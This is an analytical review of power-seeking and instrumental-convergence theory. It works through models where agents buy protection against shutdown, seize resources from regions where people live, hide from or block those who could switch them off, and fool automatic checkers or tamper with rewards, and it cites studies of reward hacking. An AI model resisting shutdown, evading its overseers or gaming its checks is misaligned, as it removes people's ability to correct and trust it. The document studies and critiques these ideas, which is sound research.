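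*Instrumental convergence*, an article on the online reference site Arbital, describes a superintelligence that wants to keep a single button pressed for as long as possible. This goal depends only on duration, but the article lists the superintelligence among the agents that might want to move matter and energy efficiently.

Extra resources can still be useful when reward is capped, because an agent may not be certain of getting the maximum. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) retells Marvin Minsky's thought experiment about a machine that turns the whole planet into computers to maximise its chance of proving a mathematical conjecture. The machine can't do better than prove it, but more computing power might make a proof more likely. If the chance of success is already 99 per cent, though, more computers can add at most one percentage point.

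### How much protection is enough

A 2022 version of Wikipedia's article *Instrumental convergence* includes "non-satiable acquisition of additional resources" in its list of basic AI drives. Cohen and Hutter argued that an agent guarding its reward camera could always use more energy to protect it. We can test this claim with an agent that already receives the maximum reward of 1 at every step, has γ = 0.999, and spends resources only on reducing its risk of termination.

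| Risk per step | Expected return | Gain over the row above | Most that further protection could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 91 | – | 909 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 409 | 500 |
| 0.0001 | 909 | 409 | 91 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 91 | 0 |

The agent always gains something from a lower risk, but eventually very little. The first two tenfold cuts add about 409 units of reward each, the third, to 0.00001, adds 81, and the fourth adds 9. If the agent has to give up 50 units of reward for each tenfold cut, it makes three and stops.

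The number of guards the agent adds depends on how much reward each one uses up and on the discount factor γ. Suppose n guards reduce the risk to 1 per cent divided by n, and each guard uses up one unit of reward when added. The ninetieth guard adds 1.01 to the expected return and the ninety-first adds 0.99, so the agent stops at 90. If each guard used up a tenth of a unit, the agent would stop at about 300. If each used up one unit but γ were 0.9999, it would stop at about 900.

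An agent that maximises expected discounted return will keep adding protection without limit only if doing so takes nothing away from its other rewards. Otherwise, more protection may always be useful, but the agent eventually reaches a point where adding it would lose more expected return than it gains. This is limited reassurance, because a very patient agent that needs few resources to protect itself might acquire a great deal of protection before stopping. How much a highly capable AI system would have to give up for protection is an empirical question that the formula can't answer.

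In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) reaches a related result without assuming that the agent adds up discounted rewards. He measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to different final outcomes. Money, energy and computing power might widen that range in every direction, whatever the agent wants to achieve. If they do, he proves that any agent that maximises expected utility and isn't indifferent between all outcomes would strictly prefer to have them. It would also accept some risk of a bad outcome to get them.

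That risk may be tiny. If an agent values its position with the extra resources at 0.61, its position without them at 0.60 and the bad outcome at 0, it will accept a risk of at most 1.6 per cent. So even a preference that every agent shares may not lead any of them to take drastic action.

Tarsney also concedes that resources that help with every goal are an idealisation. Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so his result rarely ranks the options an agent faces. He argues that instrumental convergence is a better guide to the behaviour of agents that have a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome would still have every option that a less powerful position offers.

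### Investing first and collecting later

Resources can also produce more resources, so an agent may have to decide when to stop investing and start collecting reward. Suppose it holds resources K. At each step it can either invest, which increases K by a fraction g but gives no reward, or collect, which gives a reward of K and leaves K unchanged.

Collecting from now on is worth K/(1 − γ). Investing for one step and then collecting is worth γ(1 + g)K/(1 − γ), because the resources are larger by a factor of 1 + g but everything comes one step later. Waiting therefore pays when

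γ(1 + g) > 1.

The same condition applies if the agent can convert its resources into reward only once, because it then compares a reward of K now with (1 + g)K one step later. The table uses K = 1 and growth of 2 per cent per step.

| γ | γ(1 + g) | Collect from now on | Invest 1 step first | Invest 100 steps first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.0098 | 100 | 101 | 265 |
| 0.97 | 0.9894 | 33.3 | 33.0 | 11.5 |

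The break-even discount factor is 1/1.02, or about 0.980. With a lower factor, the agent starts collecting at once and doesn't increase its resources, even though it could double them in about 35 steps.

Above this threshold, if growth never slows, the agent can always do better by investing for one more step, so no policy is optimal. An agent that postponed collecting forever would receive nothing. A limit on growth removes this problem. If resources can't exceed ten times their starting level, the agent with γ = 0.99 invests for 116 steps and then collects, for a return of about 310. An observer who watched only those 116 steps would see it accumulate resources and earn no reward, although it was maximising return throughout.

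Growth may also slow gradually. Suppose it starts near 2 per cent and falls linearly to zero as resources approach the ceiling. An agent with γ = 0.99 stops investing when growth drops to about 1.01 per cent, roughly halfway to the ceiling. One with γ = 0.999 continues until resources reach about 95 per cent of the ceiling. Turner and colleagues mention a parallel in turnpike theory, the part of economics that studies which paths of accumulation tend to be optimal.

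A cap on reward has a similar effect, since growth stops making the reward larger once the agent has enough to earn the maximum.

Shutdown risk discourages investment, because the agent may not survive to collect. If the risk is p per step and resources grow by a fraction g per step, waiting raises expected return only if γ(1 − p)(1 + g) > 1. For γ = 0.99, g = 0.02 and p = 0.01, the left side is 0.9997, so the agent does slightly better to collect immediately. If it could remove the risk, it would do better to invest. Becoming safe from shutdown can therefore give an agent a new reason to accumulate resources.

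### Regions the agent does not care about

These examples leave out where the resources come from. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) ask when an agent would take resources from a part of the world it is indifferent to.

Their universe consists of n regions. At each step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes one action in each. The resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there. An action can change the state of its own region, and it can use up or produce resources, which the agent can then move elsewhere. When the agent halts, it scores the final states:

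U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the final state of region i and Uᵢ is the value the agent gives to that state. Only the final states count and the agent doesn't discount, so this resembles a single reward at the end of an episode. In this model, resources help by making that reward larger.

An agent is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ is the same for every state of the region. It might still have a use for what it finds there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a series of actions in a region that never loses the resources put in and at some point yields extra. Their example is solar panels, which eventually pay back the energy it takes to build them. (Strictly, their definition requires every single step to return what it used, so the panels fit only if building them and recovering the energy count as one step.)

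Their main theorem compares two totals. Let u be the best total the agent can get from the other regions without taking anything from region i. Let b be a plan for the other regions that needs extra resources. Suppose a cheap lunch in region i can supply them in time, without using any resources that b needs elsewhere. If the agent is indifferent to region i, then

U(b) > u ⟹ every optimal strategy takes new resources from region i.

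A strategy that takes nothing from region i scores at most u, plus a constant for the region itself. Plan b together with the cheap lunch scores U(b) plus the same constant, which is higher, so a strategy that takes nothing from region i is not optimal.

A further theorem covers an agent that does care about region i. If the region's state can change the agent's score by at most Δuᵢ, the conclusion still holds when U(b) > u + Δuᵢ. Suppose the other regions are worth u = 50 without the extra resources and U(b) = 60 with them. The agent then takes resources from region i if that region's state can change its score by less than 10. If the state can change its score by 20, the theorem doesn't determine what the agent will do.

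The theorems show only that an optimal agent takes something from the region at some point, even if it takes very little. This is weaker than the claim in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's introduction that intelligent agents "will tend to seize all available resources".

An example called the Bit Universe supports the stronger claim. Each region contains m bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can use one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1. Its score is the number of 1s at the end, weighted by region.

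Suppose the agent gives no weight to region h, where people live, and the other regions contain at least m zeros in total. Every optimal strategy then burns all the bits in region h, or all but one. If two bits were left, the agent could raise its score by burning one to flip a 0 elsewhere or to replace a bit it had burned elsewhere.

The agent burns every bit in the region for energy because neither collecting energy nor delay lowers its score, and there is always another 0 to flip. With fewer zeros elsewhere, it could have enough energy before burning every bit. If region h has 100 bits and the other regions have only 10 zeros, burning 10 bits in region h gives the highest possible score, and burning the other 90 adds nothing.

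An agent that gives region h some weight still interferes with it. The agent sets many of the bits there to 1 and burns the rest, leaving at most one 0. The people who live there may not want either change. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that human preferences are too complicated, and too independent of the agent's preferences, for the result to suit people.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, replies that this last step goes beyond the theorems. He finds it unsurprising that an agent that cares nothing for people would treat them badly, and notes that almost any decision-maker should sometimes move resources. To show a danger to humanity, the argument would need to establish that agents are likely to find it worthwhile to take enough resources to disempower people permanently. He adds that designers choose the weights in the Bit Universe and could give region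 h a high weight, which would make resources flow into it.

A high weight on region h would stop the agent from draining it to benefit less important regions. But this would help the people there only if the agent's idea of a good state matched theirs, and the Bit Universe cannot show how hard that would be to achieve.

### When trade is better than seizure

Some writers have argued that powerful AI systems would cooperate because trade also serves almost any goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares agree that their agent would trade with people, but only while trade brought in more than force or other means. They think it is reasonable to assume trade would bring in more if the system isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

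Suppose an agent receives a reward of 5 per step while it trades, and seizing resources would bring a reward of 100 once and end the trade. The discounted return from trading is 500 when γ = 0.99, so the agent trades, but only 50 when γ = 0.9, so it seizes the resources instead.

Greater patience (a higher γ) can instead favour seizure if seizure brings a lasting gain. Suppose the agent loses 200 reward at the start by seizing resources, then gains 8 per step forever. At γ = 0.98, seizure is worth 400 − 200 = 200, compared with 250 for trade. At γ = 0.99, seizure is worth 600, compared with 500 for trade. If seizure has a one-in-five chance of failing and bringing no reward after the initial loss, its value at γ = 0.99 drops to 440, which is less than trade.

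Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that a powerful agent could take the resources of both space and the Earth. They disagree with those who expect such systems to leave people alone because space holds far more energy and matter. The agent would spare the Earth only if stripping it used more resources than it yielded, and they consider this implausible. Each square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and the average square metre carries about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in living matter.

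However, their agent can act in every region at every step, so working on Earth never keeps it from working in the asteroid belt. If it could work in only one place at a time, richer deposits elsewhere would be a reason to put off working on Earth, or never to work there if it discounted steeply enough.

The model also represents other agents only as parts of the environment whose behaviour the agent can predict. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge this and add that a perfect maximiser's strategies may be a poor guide to what a limited algorithm would find.

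### From survival to accumulation

Turner and colleagues separate the claim that an agent would avoid shutdown from the claim that it would gather resources at people's expense, though arguments about AI risk often move quickly from the first to the second. They conclude from their theorems that agents maximising average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them, if they physically could. They only conjecture that, for γ close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. They also write that they don't yet formally understand whether, when or why policies that seek POWER, their measure of an agent's ability to achieve many goals, would disempower others.

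In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad calls the move from one claim to the other "premise shifting". He points out that resistance to shutdown usually has a different role in the argument for catastrophe. It explains why people couldn't stop a system that was already trying to take control, but not why the system would try in the first place. To show that, one would have to argue that agents are likely to pursue resources or power far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad compares this with his own attitude to money, saying that he hopes to receive his salary every month but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it.

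Thorstad considers two ways to fill the gap. The first is that keeping options open requires as many resources as possible, both to pursue those options and to stop people from closing them off. Against this, he cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering people could itself close off options, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with. The second is that keeping options open is already a form of power-seeking. But power in that sense means being well placed to achieve one's goals, and an agent could seek it to help people.

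The objection correctly separates acquiring resources from the shutdown result, but the two can still be related. The agent that bought 90 guards had no use for resources except to survive. Whether such purchases harm people depends on what protection requires and where the risk comes from.

Suppose an agent with γ = 0.999 and a reward of 1 per step faces a total risk of 1 per cent per step, of which 0.8 percentage points come from people who might switch it off and 0.2 from faulty hardware. Removing the hardware risk raises its expected return from 91 to 111, while removing the risk from people raises it to 334, so the agent has a much stronger reason to remove the risk from people. But it could do this without disempowering them, by hiding, moving out of reach or giving them no cause to switch it off. Thorstad accepts that the wish to avoid shutdown would be enough for the catastrophic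 conclusion if agents regarded disempowering humanity as necessary to prevent shutdown. If people also maintain the hardware, disempowering them could increase the risk of a breakdown.

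## How many reward functions favour survival and power

In the earlier argument, avoiding shutdown raised the return because being off gave a reward of 0 and running gave more. A family of theorems supports a similar conclusion without that assumption. *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, 2019) lets the terminal state give any reward, which the agent then receives forever, so shutting down can be the best choice. But if the agent has many other futures to choose from, one of them will usually give a higher reward.

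Suppose the agent can go to any of k + 1 states and stay there permanently. The states are equally far away, and one is shutdown. If we know nothing about the reward function, we can draw each state's reward independently from the same continuous distribution. Each state is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is best with probability 1/(k + 1).

The table compares this with two cases in which a designer fixes the reward for being off. The other rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

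| Other states available (k) | Shutdown best, if its reward is drawn like the others | If its reward is 0 | If its reward is 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 95% |
| 9 | 10% | 0% | 63% |
| 99 | 1% | 0% | 0.6% |

With a shutdown reward of 0, the agent prefers to run even if it has only one alternative, as in the earlier argument. In the other two columns, the preference depends on how many alternatives it has. A shutdown reward of 0.95 is higher than the reward of most alternatives, but with 99 alternatives at least one almost always beats it. If the designer set the shutdown reward to 1, the maximum, no alternative could beat it.

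### An agent with three moves

Turner and colleagues later extended the argument to environments with chance and to rewards that need not come from one distribution. Their standard example starts with an agent that has three moves:

- **Shut down.** The agent enters a terminal state and stays there.
- **Go left.** The agent enters a room with an entrance and two inner states, upper and lower. It can stay in the lower state as long as it likes, but it has to leave the upper state after one step, though it can come back.
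- **Go right.** The agent enters a similar room, but it can stay in either inner state.

It can't get out of a room once it is inside.

Turner and colleagues use visit distributions to compare these moves before anyone has chosen a reward function. A visit distribution lists how many times a policy visits each state, with each visit discounted by γ once per step of delay. At γ = 0.9, an agent that shuts down immediately has 1 visit to the start and 9 discounted visits to the terminal state. An agent that goes right and stays in the upper state has 1 visit to the start, 0.9 to the entrance and 8.1 to the upper state. The return is the sum of each state's discounted visits multiplied by its reward. The set of visit distributions available from a state therefore captures everything the agent could do from there that affects its return.

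They then define a state's POWER, which measures how well placed an agent in that state is to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the best return the agent can get from state s under a given reward function R, and E averages over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change the reward for its current state. The factor in front converts the remainder into an amount per step.

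With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the values are easy to find.

| Where the agent is | What it can get at later steps | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | One fixed reward | 1/2 |
| Lower state of the left room | The higher of two rewards at the next step, but not always after that | (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ) |
| Either inner state of the right room | The higher of two rewards at every step | 2/3 |

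As before, one uniform draw averages 1/2 and the higher of two averages 2/3. In the left room, an agent that prefers the upper state has to alternate between the two states, so it is in the lower state at every second step. An agent that prefers the lower state stays there, so the average reward at those steps is 1/2 for all agents. This lowers POWER to about 0.59 at γ = 0.9.

POWER also depends on how long the agent has to wait for its options. Turner (2019) compares a state that offers an immediate choice of two places to stay with one that offers three after a one-step delay. The first state has POWER 2/3 and the second has 1/2 + γ/4, so the state with three options has more POWER only if γ is above 2/3.

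### Swapping the rewards

The theorems don't rely on uniform rewards. They use a counting argument, which the two rooms illustrate.

Any reward function that gives a higher return for going left than for going right can be turned into one that favours going right by swapping the rewards of matching states in the two rooms. The agent can do anything in the right room that it can do in the left, so after the swap, going right is worth at least as much as going left was, and going left is worth no more than going right was. Since going left was worth more before the swap, going right is worth more after it.

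Every reward function that favours left has its own partner that favours right, so the functions that favour left can't outnumber those that favour right. But some functions that favour right have no such partner. Suppose an agent maximises average reward, and the right room gives 3 in the lower state and 8 in the upper, while the left room gives 6 and 2. The agent goes right for an average of 8. After the two rooms' rewards are swapped, the left room gives 3 and 8, but the agent can't stay in its upper state, so its best average there is 5.5. The agent can now average 6 in the right room, so it still goes right.

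A list of rewards, one for each state, can be assigned to the states in different ways. Here, a comparison such as "right is better than left" holds for "most reward functions" if, for every such list, it is true under at least as many assignments as its reverse. Assignments that produce a tie count for neither side. Turner and colleagues state the definition for probability distributions over reward functions, which include a single known function as a special case.

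This is weaker than "most" in ordinary English, because an even split is enough. We also can't infer from it which reward functions designers are likely to choose. But it applies to every list of rewards, however unusual, and requires no assumption about how likely each reward function is.

### What the theorems require

Two of the main results concern the long-run average reward per step. For these, Turner and colleagues describe a policy by the share of time it eventually spends in each state. These shares are the policy's "long-run pattern" in the table.

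| Result | Condition | What holds for most reward functions | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 6.9 | The visit distributions available after one action include a relabelled copy of those available after another. The agent can reach the states that follow only by taking one of these two actions. | The action with more options is at least as likely to be optimal | Every γ |
| Theorem 6.13 | One set of long-run patterns includes a relabelled copy of another. No other pattern that could be uniquely best uses any of the same states. | An optimal policy is at least as likely to end up in the larger set | Average reward |
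| Corollary 6.14 | The agent can end up staying forever in at least two different states | An optimal policy is at least as likely to end up elsewhere as in any particular one of them | Average reward |

Under a slightly different condition, Proposition 6.9 also shows that the action with more options tends to lead to states with more POWER.

The proposition covers the choice between the two rooms, and the corollary gives the result about shutdown. If rewards are drawn from a uniform distribution and the agent maximises average reward, shutting down is best for about 24 per cent of reward functions, going left for 29 per cent and going right for 47 per cent.

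The corollary applies equally to staying forever in the upper state of the right room, because nothing in it is specific to shutdown. Shutdown is unusual only in that it leaves the agent with one option, while a running agent usually has several.

### The role of the discount factor

At γ = 0, the agent considers only the next state's reward. If all rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, then shutdown, the left entrance and the right entrance each have a one in three chance of being best. The extra options in the right room make no difference because they affect only later rewards.

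A simpler case shows how their influence grows with γ. Suppose the agent can either shut down or step into a corridor that leads to k states, any of which it can occupy forever. With uniform rewards, shutdown is best with probability

1/2 − γ(k − 1)/(2(k + 1)).

Turner (2019) gives the formula for k = 2, which is (3 − γ)/6.

| γ | Shutdown best, 2 states beyond the corridor | Shutdown best, 9 states |
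|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 35% | 14% |
| 0.99 | 33.5% | 10.4% |
| Approaching 1 | 33.3% | 10% |

These figures fall steadily because the rewards are uniform. With other rewards, shutdown can be best for most assignments. For example, the rewards 0, 6, 9 and 10 can be assigned to shutdown, the corridor and the two states beyond it in 24 ways. Shutdown is best in 14 of them at γ = 0.3, but in only 8 at γ = 0.99.

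This can happen because Proposition 6.9 doesn't apply. An agent that shuts down stays in the first state it enters, but an agent in the corridor has to move on, so the corridor agent's visit distributions don't include a relabelled copy of shutdown. The same is true of the room entrances in the original example. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* presents the comparison with shutdown as holding at every discount factor, but in that example the theorems establish it only for average reward.

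### When seeking POWER is a detour

The definition of POWER doesn't guarantee that optimal agents seek it. Turner and colleagues give an example in which they usually don't. An agent has two first moves. One leads to a position from which it can reach any of three final states, and the other to a position from which it can reach only two of them. With uniform rewards and γ approaching 1, the POWER of these positions is 3/4 and 2/3, but the move towards more POWER is optimal with probability only 1/3.

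Both moves can lead to two of the final states, but going through the position with more POWER takes longer. An optimal agent goes there only if the third final state, which only that position can reach, is best. Someone who had to pick a position before learning the reward function should choose the one with more POWER, but an agent that already knows its reward function can take the more direct route. So knowing which of two positions has more POWER isn't enough to predict which one an optimal agent will move to.

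### Agents that are not optimal

Trained agents are rarely optimal, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a condition called retargetability.

Their simplest example comes from the video game Pac-Man. The player can die at once by running into a ghost, or survive and end up with either an apple or a cherry. Suppose the player gives these outcomes utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order and picks the best. Of the six possible orders, the ghost is best in two and a piece of fruit is best in the other four.

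The counting works for any decision rule with adjustable settings, as long as rearranging the settings can change the choice. A rule is retargetable from death to survival if some fixed rearrangement turns every setting that favours death into one that favours survival. If n such rearrangements exist and never produce the same setting twice, at least n times as many settings favour survival as favour death. For the player who maximises utility, n is 2.

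Several different rules meet the condition. One picks an outcome at random. Another takes a number from 1 to 6 and runs into the ghost only if the number is 1. A rule that always runs into the ghost does not meet the condition, because changing its settings does not affect what it does.

The random rule shows that the result implies little about motives. A player who picks one of the three outcomes at random survives two times in three, only because two of them involve surviving, and so tends to seek power in Turner and Tadepalli's terms.

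The result also depends on what the settings control. Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari adventure game in which the player starts on a platform above a ladder and has five possible actions. Suppose that climbing down is the only way to survive. If the settings reward the first action itself, and rearranging those rewards can redirect the agent to any of the five actions, then at least four times as many settings lead it to do something else as lead it to climb down, so most settings lead to its death. If the rewards depend on where the agent ends up, most settings favour climbing down, because the agent can reach more places if it survives. Turner and Tadepalli accept that retargetability over actions is less concerning than retargetability over outcomes, and add that it is also less useful.

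Turner and Tadepalli argue informally that better learning algorithms are more retargetable over outcomes. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, doesn't explore well enough to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so rewards for things in other rooms can't affect what it learns. An algorithm that could explore three more rooms would find a sword. If it stayed in the first room because the key there was worth more, swapping the rewards for the key and the sword would make it leave. They expect the same pattern in more capable systems but call this speculation. They also say that their results are not concerning if a system's goals match human interests, and do not apply if its decisions are not retargetable.

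### Dreamland

The counting argument depends on how states are distinguished. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave, and each state there corresponds to something harmless, such as counting sheep.

Dreamland now has more options than either room, so by Proposition 6.9 most reward functions favour entering it. If it has 100 states with independent uniform rewards, an agent that maximises average reward would go there for at least 96 per cent of reward draws, because the two rooms have only four inner states between them.

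Thorstad argues that this leaves Turner and colleagues with two unappealing replies. If they accept the result, designers could remove the danger by giving agents a Dreamland. If they reply that an intelligent agent would see that one sheep-counting state is much like another, they give up the kind of argument that made shutdown look unattractive, because an agent that cared little about the number of states in Dreamland might also care little that shutdown is only one state.

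The second reply may have smaller drawbacks than Thorstad suggests. If every state in Dreamland has the same reward, Dreamland is equivalent to a single shutdown state, and the agent enters it about 24 per cent of the time. The rooms keep their advantage as long as their own states can have different rewards. Turner and Tadepalli use rewards of this kind for Montezuma's Revenge, where the reward depends only on which items the agent holds. Extra screens that show the same items then add no options that matter to the agent.

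However, this reply assumes something about which differences an agent is likely to care about. That may be reasonable, since the world outside a computer varies in more ways than a sheep counter does, but it is still an assumption about goals, and the theorems were supposed to hold for almost any goals.

### From counting to predicting

Thorstad's other objection is that an agent acts on its own values, not on rearranged versions of them. Suppose an agent values being shut down at 3 and no other state above 2. It shuts down, even though most rearrangements of its values would make it do something else. We can use these rearrangements to predict how it or similar agents will behave only if we have some reason to think that they could easily have had the rearranged values.

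He gives the example of someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. This person could not easily have valued these acts the other way round. Adding blackmail and murder to the possible crimes increases the number of rearrangements of these values that favour crime, but it hardly makes the person more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, a system that can learn about morality might reliably come to prefer shutdown to seriously harming people, however many ways there are to harm them.

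Turner's 2019 claim about Tic-Tac-Toe supports the objection. By his count, most reward functions favour keeping the game going for as long as possible, since a longer game leaves more final positions within reach. But a program that is rewarded only for winning and discounts later rewards will win as soon as it can. If we know a program has this reward function, we can't infer how it will play from what most reward functions favour.

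Turner anticipated part of this objection. He argues that random reward functions lead to conflict with people so often that designers should have a specific reason to expect their chosen one will not. He writes that the worry is not that people will build powerful agents with randomly selected goals.

The two positions are compatible. The theorems give designers reason to be cautious if they have no evidence about which goals training produces. As that evidence accumulates, the number of reward functions that favour survival and power matters less, because a training method that strongly favours harmless goals could make them likely even if a large majority of possible goals are harmful. How reliably training does this is an empirical question that neither the theorems nor Thorstad's examples answer.

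### Random desires in decision theory

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are random, and uses decision theory to work out what follows. He finds some biases, including one towards preserving current desires and one towards choices that leave less to chance.

A small calculation shows how the second bias can arise. Suppose an agent can have outcome A for certain, outcome B for certain, or a coin flip between C and D. Its utilities for the four outcomes are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The coin flip is best with probability 7/24, or about 29 per cent, and each certain option is best with probability 35 per cent. The coin flip is best less often because averaging two outcomes makes an extremely high value less likely, and an option usually needs such a value to beat all the others. With nine certain options, the coin flip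 is best less than 4 per cent of the time.

This bias need not favour survival, because being switched off may be the most predictable option an agent has. Thorstad reports that Gallow also finds a tendency to keep options open. But Gallow distinguishes this from a tendency to make those options as secure as possible, which the case for seizing control would need. According to Tarsney, Gallow does not count power-seeking among the truly convergent goals.

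### Tarsney's defence of a limited claim

Tarsney accepts that the theorems from reinforcement learning offer only limited support for the instrumental convergence thesis, because they assume discounted sums of rewards and particular kinds of environment. He instead uses finite decision trees, in which an agent makes a series of choices, chance events may occur between them, and only the final outcome has a utility. The agents' utilities are random and meet three conditions: swapping the utilities of any two outcomes gives an equally likely utility function, no range of utilities is ruled out in advance, and complete indifference has probability zero.

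Tarsney measures power by the probabilities an agent can give to final outcomes. One position is more powerful than another if it offers every set of probabilities the other offers, as well as some the other doesn't. He proves that a random agent is more likely to choose the more powerful position, because every agent finds it at least as good and some find it strictly better.

This gives him an argument for survival that does not involve counting reward functions. A dead agent cannot influence anything, so there is only one set of probabilities for what happens next in the world. A surviving agent could produce roughly the same probabilities by doing nothing, and it has other choices as well. So surviving is at least as good as dying, whatever the agent wants to happen in the world.

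Tarsney's argument assumes that being shut down and doing nothing lead to the same outcome. In Turner and colleagues' model the outcomes can differ, because the terminal state can carry a reward that the agent can't get anywhere else. An agent that wants to be off, such as Goldstein and Robinson's shutdown-seeking system, can't get what it wants by staying on and doing nothing. The argument therefore fits goals about the outside world better than goals about the agent's own state.

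He makes a similar argument for information. An agent that learns something without using up time or resources can ignore it and act as it would have anyway, so learning this way never removes an option.

Gallow warns that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without giving anything up, it is useful by definition. Tarsney replies that his results are elementary but not trivial, because they imply that an agent may give something up or take a risk to gain power. However, that risk can be tiny, as we saw when discussing resources.

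He also compares positions after relabelling their outcomes, as in the theorems about rooms. He finds that a random agent is at least as likely to choose the position with more power in this sense, and he uses an example with three outcomes to prove that it is not always more likely to do so.

| Option | Chance of outcome 1 | Chance of outcome 2 | Chance of outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
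| Down, first choice | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, second choice | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Going down offers a relabelled copy of going up, plus an extra choice, yet half of random agents go each way. An agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 goes up, an agent with the opposite preference goes down and takes the second choice, and the two preferences are equally likely. The extra choice helps only agents that would have gone down without it.

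Extra options therefore make an agent more likely to choose a position only if they sometimes change its mind.

### Turner's own qualifications

In his 2022 dissertation, Turner concludes from his theorems that the vast majority of objective functions give a higher score to plans that avoid shutdown, and he predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent system an incentive to take over the world. The theorems alone don't support claims this strong. In the theorems, "most" can mean an even split, and it means a vast majority only if staying on offers many more options than being off. The theorems also don't show that taking over the world is the way to keep those options.

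In their papers, Turner and colleagues warn that in many real tasks an agent can't observe everything relevant, and that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

A more basic difficulty is that a reward function may not describe a trained agent's goals. Turner and Tadepalli say in a footnote that they use the term loosely when they imply that it does. They cite Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, which argues that a capable learning algorithm need not produce an agent that tries to maximise reward. Reward changes the agent's network during training, but this doesn't ensure that the agent will keep pursuing reward in new situations.

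If that is right, counting reward functions is not the same as counting the goals that trained agents end up with. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that rewards and goals may still be linked, because training with different rewards would probably instil different goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. Rearranging the rewards could then redirect an agent towards outcomes that require power. They do not test this speculation.

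## From optimal policies to trained systems

A trained system has the policy it had when training stopped, which may not be optimal. Even if that policy earns plenty of reward, we can't infer from this alone what, if anything, the system is trying to achieve.

Suppose a cleaning robot has learned to go to its charger when its battery is low. It may do so because it predicts that charging will lead to more reward later. It may instead aim for clean floors, which coincided with reward in training, and charge because it can't clean on a flat battery. Or it may have learned to turn towards the charger whenever a red light comes on, without considering what happens next. These robots would behave identically in training but could behave differently in new situations.

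| What the robot learned | If somebody offers it constant reward for standing idle | If it meets an off switch that it could block |
|---|---|---|
| To pursue reward | It stands idle | It blocks the switch if being off would end the reward |
| To pursue clean floors | It keeps cleaning | It blocks the switch if it expects more dirt |
| To head for the charger at a red light | It carries on as usual | It ignores the switch |

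The results about optimal policies apply most directly to a robot that pursues reward competently. They also apply to the robot that wants clean floors, if we replace reward with clean floors. We can't use them to predict how the robot with the habit will treat an off switch, even though its habit keeps it running.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward.

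His argument that reinforcement learning generally won't produce such agents starts from what reward does during training. When the system receives reward, the learning algorithm changes the network to make the actions that led to it more likely in similar situations. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the network is dealing with rubbish, bins and arm movements, so training strengthens its tendency to find rubbish and throw it away. The robot may later work out that the button produces the reward, but it won't necessarily try to press it, because training has never reinforced doing so.

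Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward as strongly as it selects for getting high reward. For example, if an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects. He adds that proofs that a learning algorithm will find the optimal policy rely on conditions that don't hold in the real world, such as the agent trying every action at least once, which would soon destroy a real agent.

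Turner excludes AIXI, which maximises reward by design. In a note added in 2023, he limits the essay to methods that adjust a policy directly from the rewards it receives, without learning a model of the world. He also writes that he had not yet analysed training that starts from a language model.

Critics reply that reward and task completion also differ during training, and that training then favours pursuing reward. Suppose a system can solve 90 out of 100 tasks honestly and could fool the automatic checker on 5 of the others. It scores 95 if it pursues reward and 90 if it pursues honest completion. But training can reinforce fooling the checker only if the system sometimes tries it. Even then, the system may have learned to get answers past the checker without valuing the reward signal itself.

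Another reply is that language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Thoughts about reward can therefore occur early in reinforcement learning, when they could be reinforced. Turner has since accepted this point and thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously.

The evidence from trained systems is limited. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. Two of the studies found that models exploited flaws in their rewards, and some models went from simple exploits to tampering with the reward directly. But tampering was rare, and neither study confirmed that it arises under natural conditions.

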